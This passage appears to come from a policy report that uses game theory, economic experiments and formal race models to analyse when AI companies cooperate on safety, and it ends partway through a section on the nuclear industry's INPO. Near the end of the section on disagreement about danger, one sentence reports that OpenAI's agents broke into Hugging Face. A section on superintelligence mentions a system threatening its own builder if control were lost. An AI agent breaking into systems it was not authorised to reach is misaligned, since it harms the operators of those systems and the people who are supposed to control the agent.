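In the first two rows, each careless company adds 10 percentage points of risk, roughly as if their accidents were independent. Doubling the size of the disaster from 20 to 40 solves the problem. In the third row the disaster is just as large, but a second careless company adds no risk. This could happen if all the companies use the same method and it is either dangerous or harmless. In the last row, one careless company is fairly safe and two are very dangerous, perhaps because a careful company can contain its rival's mistakes, or because two racing companies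 push each other to take greater risks.

The reason for these differences is easiest to see by subtracting. Before counting disasters, defecting earns a company 3 more than cooperating, whatever its rival does. Against a cooperator, it also raises the chance of disaster from zero to r₁. Against a defector, it raises the chance from r₁ to r₂. The gains from cooperating are therefore:

a − c = r₁L − 3

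b − d = (r₂ − r₁)L − 3

A company should cooperate when the risk it would add by defecting, multiplied by its loss in a disaster, L, is greater than 3. A larger disaster therefore strengthens the case for cooperating only if defecting adds risk. If r₁ and r₂ are equal, a company that is certain its rival will defect should defect too, even if L is 400 or 4,000, because the danger is the same either way and defecting lets it keep its customers.

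A larger disaster still helps in that Stag Hunt by reducing the trust a company needs to cooperate. The trust threshold is 3/(r₁L), so it falls from 3/4 when L is 40 to 3/40 when L is 400. Fear is then a good reason for a company to cooperate, but only if it has some hope that its rival will do the same.

In the Chicken example, where trust discourages cooperation, a company should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is less than about 66 percent likely to cooperate.

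### "They will do it anyway"

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) analyses a similar game about *recursive self-improvement*, in which each AI system designs a better successor. Starting the process is worth 1 to the player who starts it and does each player r in expected damage. If two projects do twice the damage of one, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma at r = 3/4, while at r = 3/2 neither player should start, whatever the other does. If two projects are no more dangerous than one, the game is a Stag Hunt at r = 3/2. Each player then needs to be two thirds sure that the other will hold back, by the formula for the trust threshold. Conitzer thinks the truth is probably between these two assumptions about damage.

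Conitzer compares the Stag Hunt to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, but if the house is flammable, a single candle will burn all of it down. Neither would light one if living there alone. But a tenant whose neighbour always lights candles is no safer for not lighting any. Conitzer suggests that the tenants could both end up lighting candles out of habit, if they had always used tiny ones and then only large ones were for sale. AI companies have similarly become used to everyone pressing ahead with weaker systems, so they may expect everyone to press ahead with self-improving ones.

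Tan reaches a bleaker conclusion about a race that has already begun and in which the winner takes nearly everything. A disaster would hurt both players equally, so each expects the same loss whether it deploys first or waits, and the loss doesn't affect when it deploys. Both deploy as early as they would if there were no danger. A bigger potential disaster therefore deters nobody and only increases the number of cases in which deploying does more harm than good.

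Tan contrasts this with work by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that a high enough risk turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a game in which mutual restraint is stable. The results differ mainly because Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider players who are still deciding whether to race, while Tan considers players who each assume the other is racing. When r₁ and r₂ are equal, the common-disaster model produces Abraham, Kavner and Moon's result if trust is high and Tan's if trust is zero. Tan's result also depends on the prize for winning, which looks less decisive if leads last only a few months.

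A company with many rivals may find it even easier to think that its own restraint is pointless, because it makes less difference when rivals are likely to cause the disaster anyway. Suppose each careless company has an independent 10 percent chance of causing the disaster. The first adds 10 percentage points of risk, but an eighth adds only 4.8, because there is already a 52 percent chance that one of the other seven will cause it. If each has a 50 percent chance, the eighth adds only 0.4 points. The eighth company's loss from the disaster would have to be about 63 in the first case and 768 in the second to outweigh a gain of 3 from defecting.

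### Experiments with a common loss

In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues tested how people respond to this kind of danger, using a game in which groups had to raise money to prevent "dangerous climate change". Each of six players started with €40 and gave €0, €2 or €4 to a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account held less than €120 at the end, every player risked losing whatever money they had left. The chance of this was 90, 50 or 10 percent, with ten groups facing each:

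| Chance of losing everything | Expected earnings if everyone gives €20 | Expected earnings if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At 10 percent, the groups did better by giving nothing and accepting the risk, and at 50 percent, reaching the target gained them nothing on average. The players had a clear common interest in success only at 90 percent, and even then half of the groups failed. Most groups therefore needed a large shared loss to succeed, but it was often not enough.

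Players also contributed more when the risk was higher in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*. They had to give 50 points each on average to avert a loss. In the first wave of the experiment, they gave about 51 when the chance of the loss was 90 percent and 48 when it was 60 percent. The difference was small, but the average reached the target only at the higher risk.

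The players in Milinski's game could not talk. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, had 351 students in Kunming, China, play a similar game with a 50 percent chance of loss. In some groups, the players could answer up to five yes/no questions between rounds, for example to show whether they expected to reach the target. The share of groups that succeeded was roughly:

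| Players in the group | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Just over 50% | Over 90% |
| 7 | Over 30% | Over 60% |
| 11 | 10% | 20% |

There were only 8 to 11 groups of each kind, but the researchers found nearly the same success rates when they repeated the experiment in northern China and with volunteers from 33 countries. Silent groups that fell behind tended to give up. Groups that communicated also fell behind at first, but then recovered or narrowly missed the target. About eight companies are at the frontier of AI, so they are closest in number to the groups of seven. They can say much more to one another than the players could, but they have no fixed target for judging when they have done enough.

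### When nobody knows where the danger begins

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players don't know how much effort is needed to avoid a shared loss. They put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip contributed paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the group contributed too few chips, each player lost a large sum.

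When the players knew that their group needed 150 chips and that failure would cost each of them €15, eight of ten groups succeeded. When they knew only that failure would cost between €10 and €20, all ten succeeded. But when a spinning wheel would later set the number of chips needed, anywhere from 100 to 200, none of the 20 groups succeeded, whether or not the players knew the size of the loss. Sixteen of them were certain to fail before the wheel was spun, and the other four had at least an 80 percent chance of failing.

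The arithmetic is the same as in the common-disaster model. Suppose the target is exactly 150 and everyone else gives 15 chips. A player who gives none saves €6 on chips but causes the €15 loss, so giving a fair share is best and the game is a Stag Hunt. If the target could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The player who buys it gains €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the chip itself, but an expensive chip costs €1. Since the ten players together would gain €2 from that chip, the game is now a Prisoner's Dilemma.

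Uncertainty about the target also made players' pledges less reliable. Before contributing, each player proposed a group total and pledged an amount, but neither was binding. When the target was known, 98 percent of players gave at least what they had pledged. When the target was unknown but the loss was known, groups proposed an average of 166 chips and pledged 158, but gave only 77. Many players used their proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute. Both groups that missed a known target did so because one of their ten players gave far less than promised, so a single defector could cause failure even when the group had a strong common interest.

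Barrett had written in an earlier article on climate treaties that when avoiding a threshold is valuable enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement". Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, investigated how precisely people must know the threshold for this to work. They used the same game with five ranges:

| Chips needed | Value to a player of one more expensive chip (cost €1) | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
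|---|---|---|
| 150 | Prevents the whole €15 loss | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

These values assume that the others are giving their share of the highest amount that might be needed. In theory, cooperation should become unsustainable once the range is wider than 15.8 chips, the point at which giving another expensive chip is worth exactly what it costs. Cooperation collapsed between ranges of 10 and 20, as predicted. The results in the first and last rows shouldn't count as a second confirmation, because they match the 2012 results so closely that they probably come from the same groups.

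Learning more about the threshold halfway through can help a group reach it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play a ten-round game in which missing a shared fundraising target cost each player 90 percent of their remaining money. Some groups knew that the target was $120, and the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly learned that it was between $84 and $156, and others that it was between $108 and $132. Nine of the ten groups that knew the target from the start raised at least $120. Among the groups that started out uncertain, three of ten raised that much with no further information, four of ten after learning the wider range, and seven of ten after learning the narrower one.

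The precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half, but there were so few groups that the difference in success rates could be due to chance. Only two of the ten groups that received the warning raised the $132 that would have made them completely safe. Split equally, that was $22 per player, $2 more than an equal share of $120.

### What an unknown threshold means for AI

Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be, or how little testing it needs to have had, before it could cause a catastrophe. The risk might also rise gradually rather than at a single threshold. Either way, a company deciding whether to test for another month can't know whether that month will prevent a catastrophe, much as a student can't know whether buying one more chip will reach a target that lies somewhere between 100 and 200. The experiments suggest that companies in this position would propose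 ambitious common goals, promise somewhat less than those goals require, and do less than they promised.

Warnings of an ill-defined danger can still do some good, since earlier work reviewed by Hurlstone and colleagues suggests that an uncertain threshold produces more cooperation than no threshold at all. Cooperation can also survive more uncertainty when the stakes are higher. If failure had cost each player €150 instead of €15, the limit in Barrett and Dannenberg's game would have been about 158 chips instead of 15.8, and the range from 100 to 200 would have been well within it. An AI company could lose far more in a catastrophe than it spends on safety. But this helps only if the company takes that loss into account, and a company that cares only about profit can't lose more than its own value.

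Where there is no clear natural threshold, people can set one. Conitzer observes that defining a red line could make the decision to start recursive self-improvement a sharp one. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend similar strategies for the climate, pointing to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that don't take part. A country can know exactly what it will lose by staying out, even if it is unsure how much damage the ozone layer can tolerate. For AI, governments or suppliers could set a known penalty for a specific failure, such as releasing a model without an agreed set of tests. Every company would then know when it was about to cross the line, although the line might be in the wrong place.

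### When companies disagree about the danger

Players in the games above all have the same information about the risk, but AI companies have to make their own estimates. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI to list conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing computer security weaknesses to ensuring that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants were imagining quite different outcomes. If people who share a concern about the process disagree this much, companies with money at stake are unlikely to agree more.

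Suppose a cautious company puts L at 40 and a sceptical rival puts it at 20, with r₁ and r₂ both at 0.1. The sceptic does better by defecting whatever the cautious company does, since r₁L is only 2. The cautious company is in a Stag Hunt and needs to be 75 percent sure that its rival will cooperate before it cooperates itself. If it thinks there is an even chance that its rival is a sceptic, it should defect, even though it takes the danger seriously. Askell and colleagues describe the same problem, in which a less cautious company expects to lose less by defecting, so a more cautious one has less reason to expect cooperation and more reason to fear what its rival will do.

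The more companies there are, the more likely at least one of them is to badly underestimate the danger. If each of eight companies has an independent 10 percent chance of doing so, there is a 57 percent chance that at least one does.

But companies don't have to agree on the value of L. When each careless company adds 10 percentage points of risk, any company that puts L above 30 should cooperate whatever its rivals do, so a company that puts it at 35 and one that puts it at 350 would make the same choice. The estimates matter more when a second careless company adds no risk, because the company at 35 would need to be 86 percent sure that its rival will cooperate, and the company at 350 only 9 percent. Evidence that persuades the least worried company is therefore more useful than evidence that further alarms the most worried one.

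A visible accident might provide such evidence, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was at least hard to ignore. Tan doubts that these "warning shots" will slow the race, because they leave the prize for winning intact. The prize does remain, but an accident that every company sees can also change what each expects the others to do. Experiencing a disaster doesn't automatically have this effect. In *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, contributions did not rise significantly between the study's waves before and after the Covid-19 pandemic began, though people learn little from a pandemic about the risk of losing money in a game.

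### "Better us than them"

Fear of disaster can even give a company a reason to race. It may think that its rivals will build a dangerous system whatever it does, and that the world would be safer if a careful company got there first. Askell and colleagues mention an extreme version, in which a company thinks its own system is worse than no system but releases it because it thinks a rival's would be worse still. In the common-disaster model, such a company believes that r₂ is below r₁, meaning that joining the race makes a disaster less likely. The bigger the disaster, the more reason the company has to race if it expects its rival to race.

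Racing a more dangerous rival can lower the risk of a disaster. Suppose the rival has a 20 percent chance of causing one if it leads unchallenged, while the company would have a 10 percent chance if it led. Racing gives the company an even chance of leading. If neither becomes less careful as a result, the overall risk falls from 20 to 15 percent.

But racing leaves less time for testing. If the closer contest raises both risks by half, to 30 and 15 percent, the overall risk is 22.5 percent, and the company's attempt to prevent a disaster has made one more likely. In this example, the argument for racing fails if both risks rise by more than a third. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also objects that racing threatens cautious development and gives society less time to adapt, and that its benefits may be smaller than its supporters think.

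*Against racing to AGI* argues that racing also makes opponents more likely to race. The company's calculation assumed that its rival would race regardless. Suppose instead that the rival might hold back if the company did, and that there is no danger if both hold back. Holding back would then be safer as long as the chance of the rival doing the same was above 25 percent, even if racing made nobody less careful. A company that starts racing because it is sure its rival will race may never find out that it was wrong, since the rival will probably race in response.

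The rival may also be making the same argument. If two companies each believe they are the more careful one, at least one is mistaken, and neither is a neutral judge. Outside inspectors could compare their safety work, but the company judged less careful might not accept the result. A more practical test is for each company to offer to slow down if the other does, with enough inspection for each to confirm that the other has slowed down. A company that races only because it fears a careless winner should be glad to accept that offer.

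## What formal models of AI races say about the three factors

So far we have mostly taken the payoffs from cooperating and defecting as given. A race model derives them from how a company wins, how much it gains by cutting safety and what can cause a disaster. The numbers in these models are illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how likely an AI disaster is. But the models can show which features of a race make trust, shared gains or shared losses matter.

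### Cutting safety to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. The model randomly assigns each team a capability between 0 and µ, and each team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster. Bova and colleagues later adapted this model to study the Windfall Clause.

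Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. A company might have a high e without being hostile to its rival, for example if it would go bankrupt by coming second.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, while losing is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity. The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which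 leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster, as in the Windfall Clause example.

A larger shared loss makes this race safer. Enmity (e) is what a team loses if a rival wins, divided by what it loses in a disaster. Suppose winning is worth 10, a rival's victory 0 and a disaster −10. A team then loses 10 if a rival wins and 20 in a disaster, so e is 0.5. If the disaster were worth −30, e would fall to 0.25, and a leader with the same 0.2 lead would choose a safety level of 0.8.

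Trust plays no part in the calculation, because the teams choose once, at the same time, and each correctly works out what the others will do. If both teams in the example chose full safety, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the follower's from 0.2 to 0.5. But a follower that expected the leader to choose full safety could win by choosing a safety level just under 0.8, which would raise its expected payoff to almost 0.8. An agreement would therefore work only if the leader could check the follower's safety level and respond in time.

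### When it is dangerous to know a rival's capability

Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With µ at 2, so that skill can matter up to twice as much as abandoning all safety, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
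|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| 8 | 1 | 75% | 78% | 78% |

Cutting safety a little only slightly improves a team's chance of winning if it knows nothing about capabilities, but a team that knows it is barely ahead may be certain to lose unless it makes that small cut. Knowing that it is far ahead would let a team be more careful. However, two teams that know nothing about capabilities already choose full safety in this table, so more information can only reduce safety.

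Knowing every team's capability is sometimes safer than knowing only one's own. If skill matters little and enmity is low, a team that knows only that it is weak will take large risks, even though its rivals may be just as weak. With two teams, µ at 0.5 and enmity at 0.2, the chance of disaster is 72 percent when teams know only their own capability and 35 percent when they know both.

The result also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) varies how decisive a small lead is. It finds that states take less risk overall when all capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except in highly decisive races. States that discover they are far apart compete less, which can outweigh the extra danger from states that discover they are close. If the lead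 in AI keeps changing within months, a small lead is not very decisive, and publishing capabilities is less dangerous than the table suggests.

These results don't justify hiding safety effort. No team in the model by Armstrong and colleagues can observe another's safety level before choosing its own, and the example with the 0.2 lead shows how much both teams could gain if they could. In practice, it is hard to reveal safety effort without also revealing capabilities, since a test for dangerous abilities also measures what an AI system can do. An outside auditor could reduce the problem by reporting whether a company ran the agreed tests and acted on the results, without publishing the scores.

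### More competitors

Adding teams usually makes the race closer. With capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the average gap between the best two teams is 0.67 when there are two teams and 0.22 when there are eight. At an enmity of 0.5, with all capabilities public, going from two teams to eight raises the chance of disaster from 23 to 59 percent. But adding teams lowers the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against several rivals. With capabilities spread between 0 and 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

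*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In the model, each firm divides limited resources between safety and speed, which improves its chance of being first. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

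The authors include consolidation among the policies that could help in some circumstances. But mergers would also weaken price competition, and two remaining firms with high enmity could still run a dangerous race.

### When developers copy whoever earns the most

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) assume that developers imitate more successful developers instead of calculating the best strategy. They simulate a population of 100 developers who race in pairs. Some always develop safely, some always develop unsafely, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move. Safe development lowers a developer's earnings in every round. Unsafe development is faster but may end in a disaster that wipes out the developer's earnings. In the main version, the disaster hurts only the developer who caused it, but the researchers report similar results when others share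 the loss.

In a short race, the prize at the end is worth far more than anything developers earn on the way. Suppose unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast and ends in disaster 60 percent of the time. If two safe developers each earn 1 per unit of time, the payoffs are roughly:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 1.2 | 0.6 |

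Two unsafe developers share the prize, as two safe developers do, and reach it 1.5 times as fast. But they keep it only 40 percent of the time, so each earns 0.6 times what it would if both were safe. An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, so it earns twice as much, or 1.2 times what it would if both were safe. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and unsafe development spreads through the population even though everyone would earn more if all were safe.

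Repeating the calculation for other disaster probabilities gives:

| Chance that unsafe development ends in disaster | Best for developers as a group | What spreads | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | No common interest in safety |
| 33% to 67% | Safe | Unsafe | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Stag Hunt with a trust threshold above 1/2 |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Stag Hunt with a trust threshold below 1/2 |

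Han and colleagues call the range from 33 to 78 percent the dilemma zone, but its two parts need different remedies. At 60 percent, trust alone does not help. At 70 percent, a developer that is at least 82 percent sure its rival will be safe should be safe too, so strong reassurance could work where imitation fails. If unsafe development were three times as fast as safe development, safe conduct would spread only above 89 percent.

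Long races favour safety more than short ones do, because the prize counts for less than the earnings from each round. In the researchers' example, each round brings a benefit of 4 and the prize is 10,000, which works out to 100 a round over 100 rounds but only 0.01 a round over a million. With a 60 percent chance of disaster, unsafe developers take over the population in short races, while safe developers and those who copy their rival do better in long ones.

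When disaster is unlikely, safe conduct can spread in a long race even though developers would earn more by taking risks. Han and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging risk-taking in some cases. But they measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. If accidents also harm the public, more caution may be worthwhile even when it reduces developers' earnings.

### The same kind of race with people

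Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested a version of this race on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired online participants, who chose safe or unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points but risked losing everything. That risk rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

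At the 90 percent maximum, two players who were always unsafe could expect about 7 points each, compared with 59 each for a safe pair. The 338 participants in the main analysis still chose unsafe development 56 percent of the time at this level, the same as at 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted that people would be safer at 90. The rate was 64 percent at the lowest risk, but the researchers added that group later and recruited it from a different mix of countries, so the difference may not be due to risk alone.

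The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, a player's odds of doing the same were about twice as high. This fits the earlier evidence on conditional cooperators. However, the researchers looked for the pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they don't claim it shows cause and effect.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just been safe, players who trailed were more likely to choose unsafe development, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. After making an unsafe move themselves, players who trailed tended to be less likely to choose unsafe development. The rules also exempted losers from setbacks, but a real company that is behind can still cause an accident and get sued for it.

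*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play the same game and extends it to more than two companies. The leading models followed more extreme policies than people did, so simulations with them may poorly predict how human executives would behave.

### Safety improvements that backfire

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to gain a decisive military or political advantage from a technology. In each period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy a modest version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The powerful version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that hurts both states. A state that waits long enough masters the technology and can deploy it safely, unless its rival has ended the race by then.

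Making a technology safer can make this race more dangerous. In one of the researchers' examples, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has a 21 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can hold back while one is ahead and deploy only the modest version if the other catches up. The chance that the race ends in disaster is then about 4 percent. If research cuts the 21 percent to 16, the risk per attempt is no longer high enough to deter them. Both states deploy their most powerful version straight away, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 17 percent.

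The 4 percent figure also depends on trust. The model sometimes has several possible outcomes, and the researchers report the safest one. When the temptation to take risks is moderate, each state may hold back only if it expects the other to do so.

A state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up if enmity is high and its inferior technology still has a reasonable chance of winning. Catching up lets it achieve the same performance more safely and gives it less reason to gamble. If enmity is low or its technology is poor, the state that is behind waits, and closing the gap makes the race riskier. Higher enmity never makes the race safer in this model.

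Stafford and colleagues wrote mainly about states, but companies also choose between a powerful system they don't fully understand and a safer, less capable one. A safety technique that removes some of a model's dangers could likewise lead a company to release the model too early. The idea of a desperate laggard applies less well to companies, because a company that loses one round of AI competition can usually compete in the next. But a company that is running out of money may not be able to wait for the next release.

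*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a companion model, studies a pact with shared gains, in which the leader shares technical discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology. The pact can enforce itself because each side keeps its promise so that it continues to receive what the other provides. When being ahead is very valuable, the pact works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow. An AI company could offer a rival safety tools on similar terms, if antitrust law allows it.

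### Racing as a problem of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) would be a "trust dilemma", which this report calls a Stag Hunt. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive.

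They then argue that these assumptions make racing dangerous even for the winner:

- A rival that expects to become defenceless has reason to attack the project before it succeeds.
- A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the state that built it if that state lost control.
- Whoever controlled the system could overpower the country's own democratic institutions.

A state has to get past all three dangers to benefit. If it had an 80 percent chance of getting past each one, its overall chance would be 51 percent. If failure is worth nothing, racing against a rival that holds back would then make sense only if success were worth almost twice as much as mutual restraint. If success is worth less than that, each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and the problem is trust. But a government that is confident of keeping control might put its chances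 much higher and see the same race as a Prisoner's Dilemma.

The argument is weaker for companies. They don't normally attack each other's data centres, so most of the danger of war doesn't apply to them unless a government intervenes. Losing control of a system would threaten a company as much as a state, but executives may see less danger in concentrated power if they expect to hold it.

Verification could also be harder between companies than between states. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But an AI company may use the same researchers and chips for both frontier research and ordinary products.

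Fudenberg and Koh model companies directly and ask when they would agree to *pacing*, which means slowing development enough for safety work to keep up. Two companies each choose a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). A safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. While the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster can occur at any time and end both companies' profits. Each company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

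Take α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2. If both companies race, their profits grow at a rate of 1. If both pace, profits grow at half that rate but the companies avoid the danger. Racing together therefore adds 0.5 to growth. In the simplest version, the rate at which disasters occur is constant above the threshold:

| Disaster rate | What the companies can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only, because the extra growth is worth the risk |
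| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing, because a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing |

The upper limit is higher because a company that slows down alone gives up growth from its own capability, while its rival's growth still reduces its profits. At an effective rate of 0.9, each company would rather both paced (worth 0.40 per unit of its initial profits) than both raced (about 0.345). But neither wants to slow down alone, because a company with a small lead that did so temporarily while its rival kept racing would get only about 0.340.

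In the middle range, the threat of a future race can keep both companies to the agreement if each notices quickly when the other speeds up. Secrecy delays detection, because a company can build a lead with internal models before its rival sees them. The agreement can survive a longer delay when the danger is greater, about seven times as long at a constant disaster rate of 0.9 as at 0.6. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal progress.

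Pacing also becomes harder to start if the companies are already far above the safety threshold. A long pause would sacrifice a lot of growth, and the danger would continue until safety work caught up, so a leader may prefer to keep racing. Waiting until the danger is obvious could therefore make an agreement less likely, even though the companies would have more to fear.

### Why the models disagree

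| Model | More trust | More to gain from joint restraint | Larger or likelier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No direct effect | Safer if the loser shares the gain, because enmity falls | Safer, because enmity falls |
| Han and colleagues, short race | Helps only when disaster is likely enough to make the race a Stag Hunt | Safe conduct spreads at lower disaster probabilities | Safe conduct spreads once disaster is likely enough |
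| Stafford and colleagues | Helps when temptation is moderate | Safer or no change, if enmity falls | A worse disaster never adds risk, but a less likely one can |
| Katzke and Futerman | Decides whether states race | States need less trust | States need less trust |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Decides the outcome at moderate risk | Companies can sustain pacing at lower disaster rates | Favours pacing, and rules out permanent racing if high enough |

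The models disagree most about trust, mainly because they differ on whether a company's restraint can change what its rival does. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose only once, so nobody can reward or punish restraint. Restraint is just as futile in Tan's model, where the players expect each other to keep racing. Those players are also identical and can't make waiting more productive by investing more in safety research. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, companies can watch each other and adjust, so trust can be self-fulfilling. Real AI companies can also watch each other and adjust, as long as they release AI models often and can test one another's products.

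The disagreement about transparency has a related cause. Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as a matter of luck, so a leader who learns a rival's capability learns only how much safety it has to sacrifice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capability depends on how fast a company chose to develop, so revealing it shows whether the company has kept its promise to slow down. A real company's capability reflects both its choices and its luck. Publishing it is more likely to help if companies can use it to check an existing agreement, and more likely to hurt if they are only trying to win.

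The effect of safety research also depends on the model. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, faster safety progress helps because companies can develop faster without going above the threshold. If g rises from 1/2 to 3/4, pacing becomes possible at a disaster rate of 0.25 instead of 0.5. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a modest safety improvement can backfire by making a risky deployment more attractive than waiting. Research that increases the benefit of waiting is therefore more likely to help than research that only makes a risky deployment slightly less dangerous.

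*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* divides the pressure to race into impatience, the risk each developer imposes on others, and the contest to be first. An agreement among companies could end the contest between them, but it wouldn't make them less impatient or make them count the harm to outsiders.

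## What happened when nuclear and chemical companies tried to cooperate on safety

The American nuclear and chemical industries each tried to cooperate on safety after a disaster. Nuclear operators set up a body that inspects its members and that a powerful regulator backs. Chemical companies adopted codes and reported on themselves. Companies with their own money and reputations at stake are a better guide to AI developers than students in experiments are. But companies were not randomly assigned to the schemes, so it is harder to tell what caused the results.

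### Nuclear operators as hostages

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. *40 Years After*, a retrospective by the insurance broker Marsh, reports that nobody was injured but that the cleanup took 14 years and cost more than $1 billion. The accident also hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Shares in electric utilities fell, and regulators had still not approved a new American nuclear plant by 2008, according to Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, published that year.

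The operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its first chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee", which is the central idea of Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). An accident at the worst-run plant threatened every operator, so even the best operators had a reason to care how the others ran their plants.

By the end of 1980, every utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By 1985, INPO had more than 400 employees and a yearly budget of $44 million, according to *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996). It inspects plants, accredits training programmes, helps operators fix recurring faults and tells every member what has gone wrong at other plants.

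INPO also rates each plant, and at a yearly meeting the chief executives hear how their plants compare. A poor rating is embarrassing, and it can be expensive, because the operators' mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A careless operator can therefore lose standing and money before it has an accident, which lowers c and d, its payoffs from defecting.

INPO can't close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a member. The NRC then inspected the member itself and, in one of the two cases, ordered a shutdown.

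### Whether INPO made plants safer

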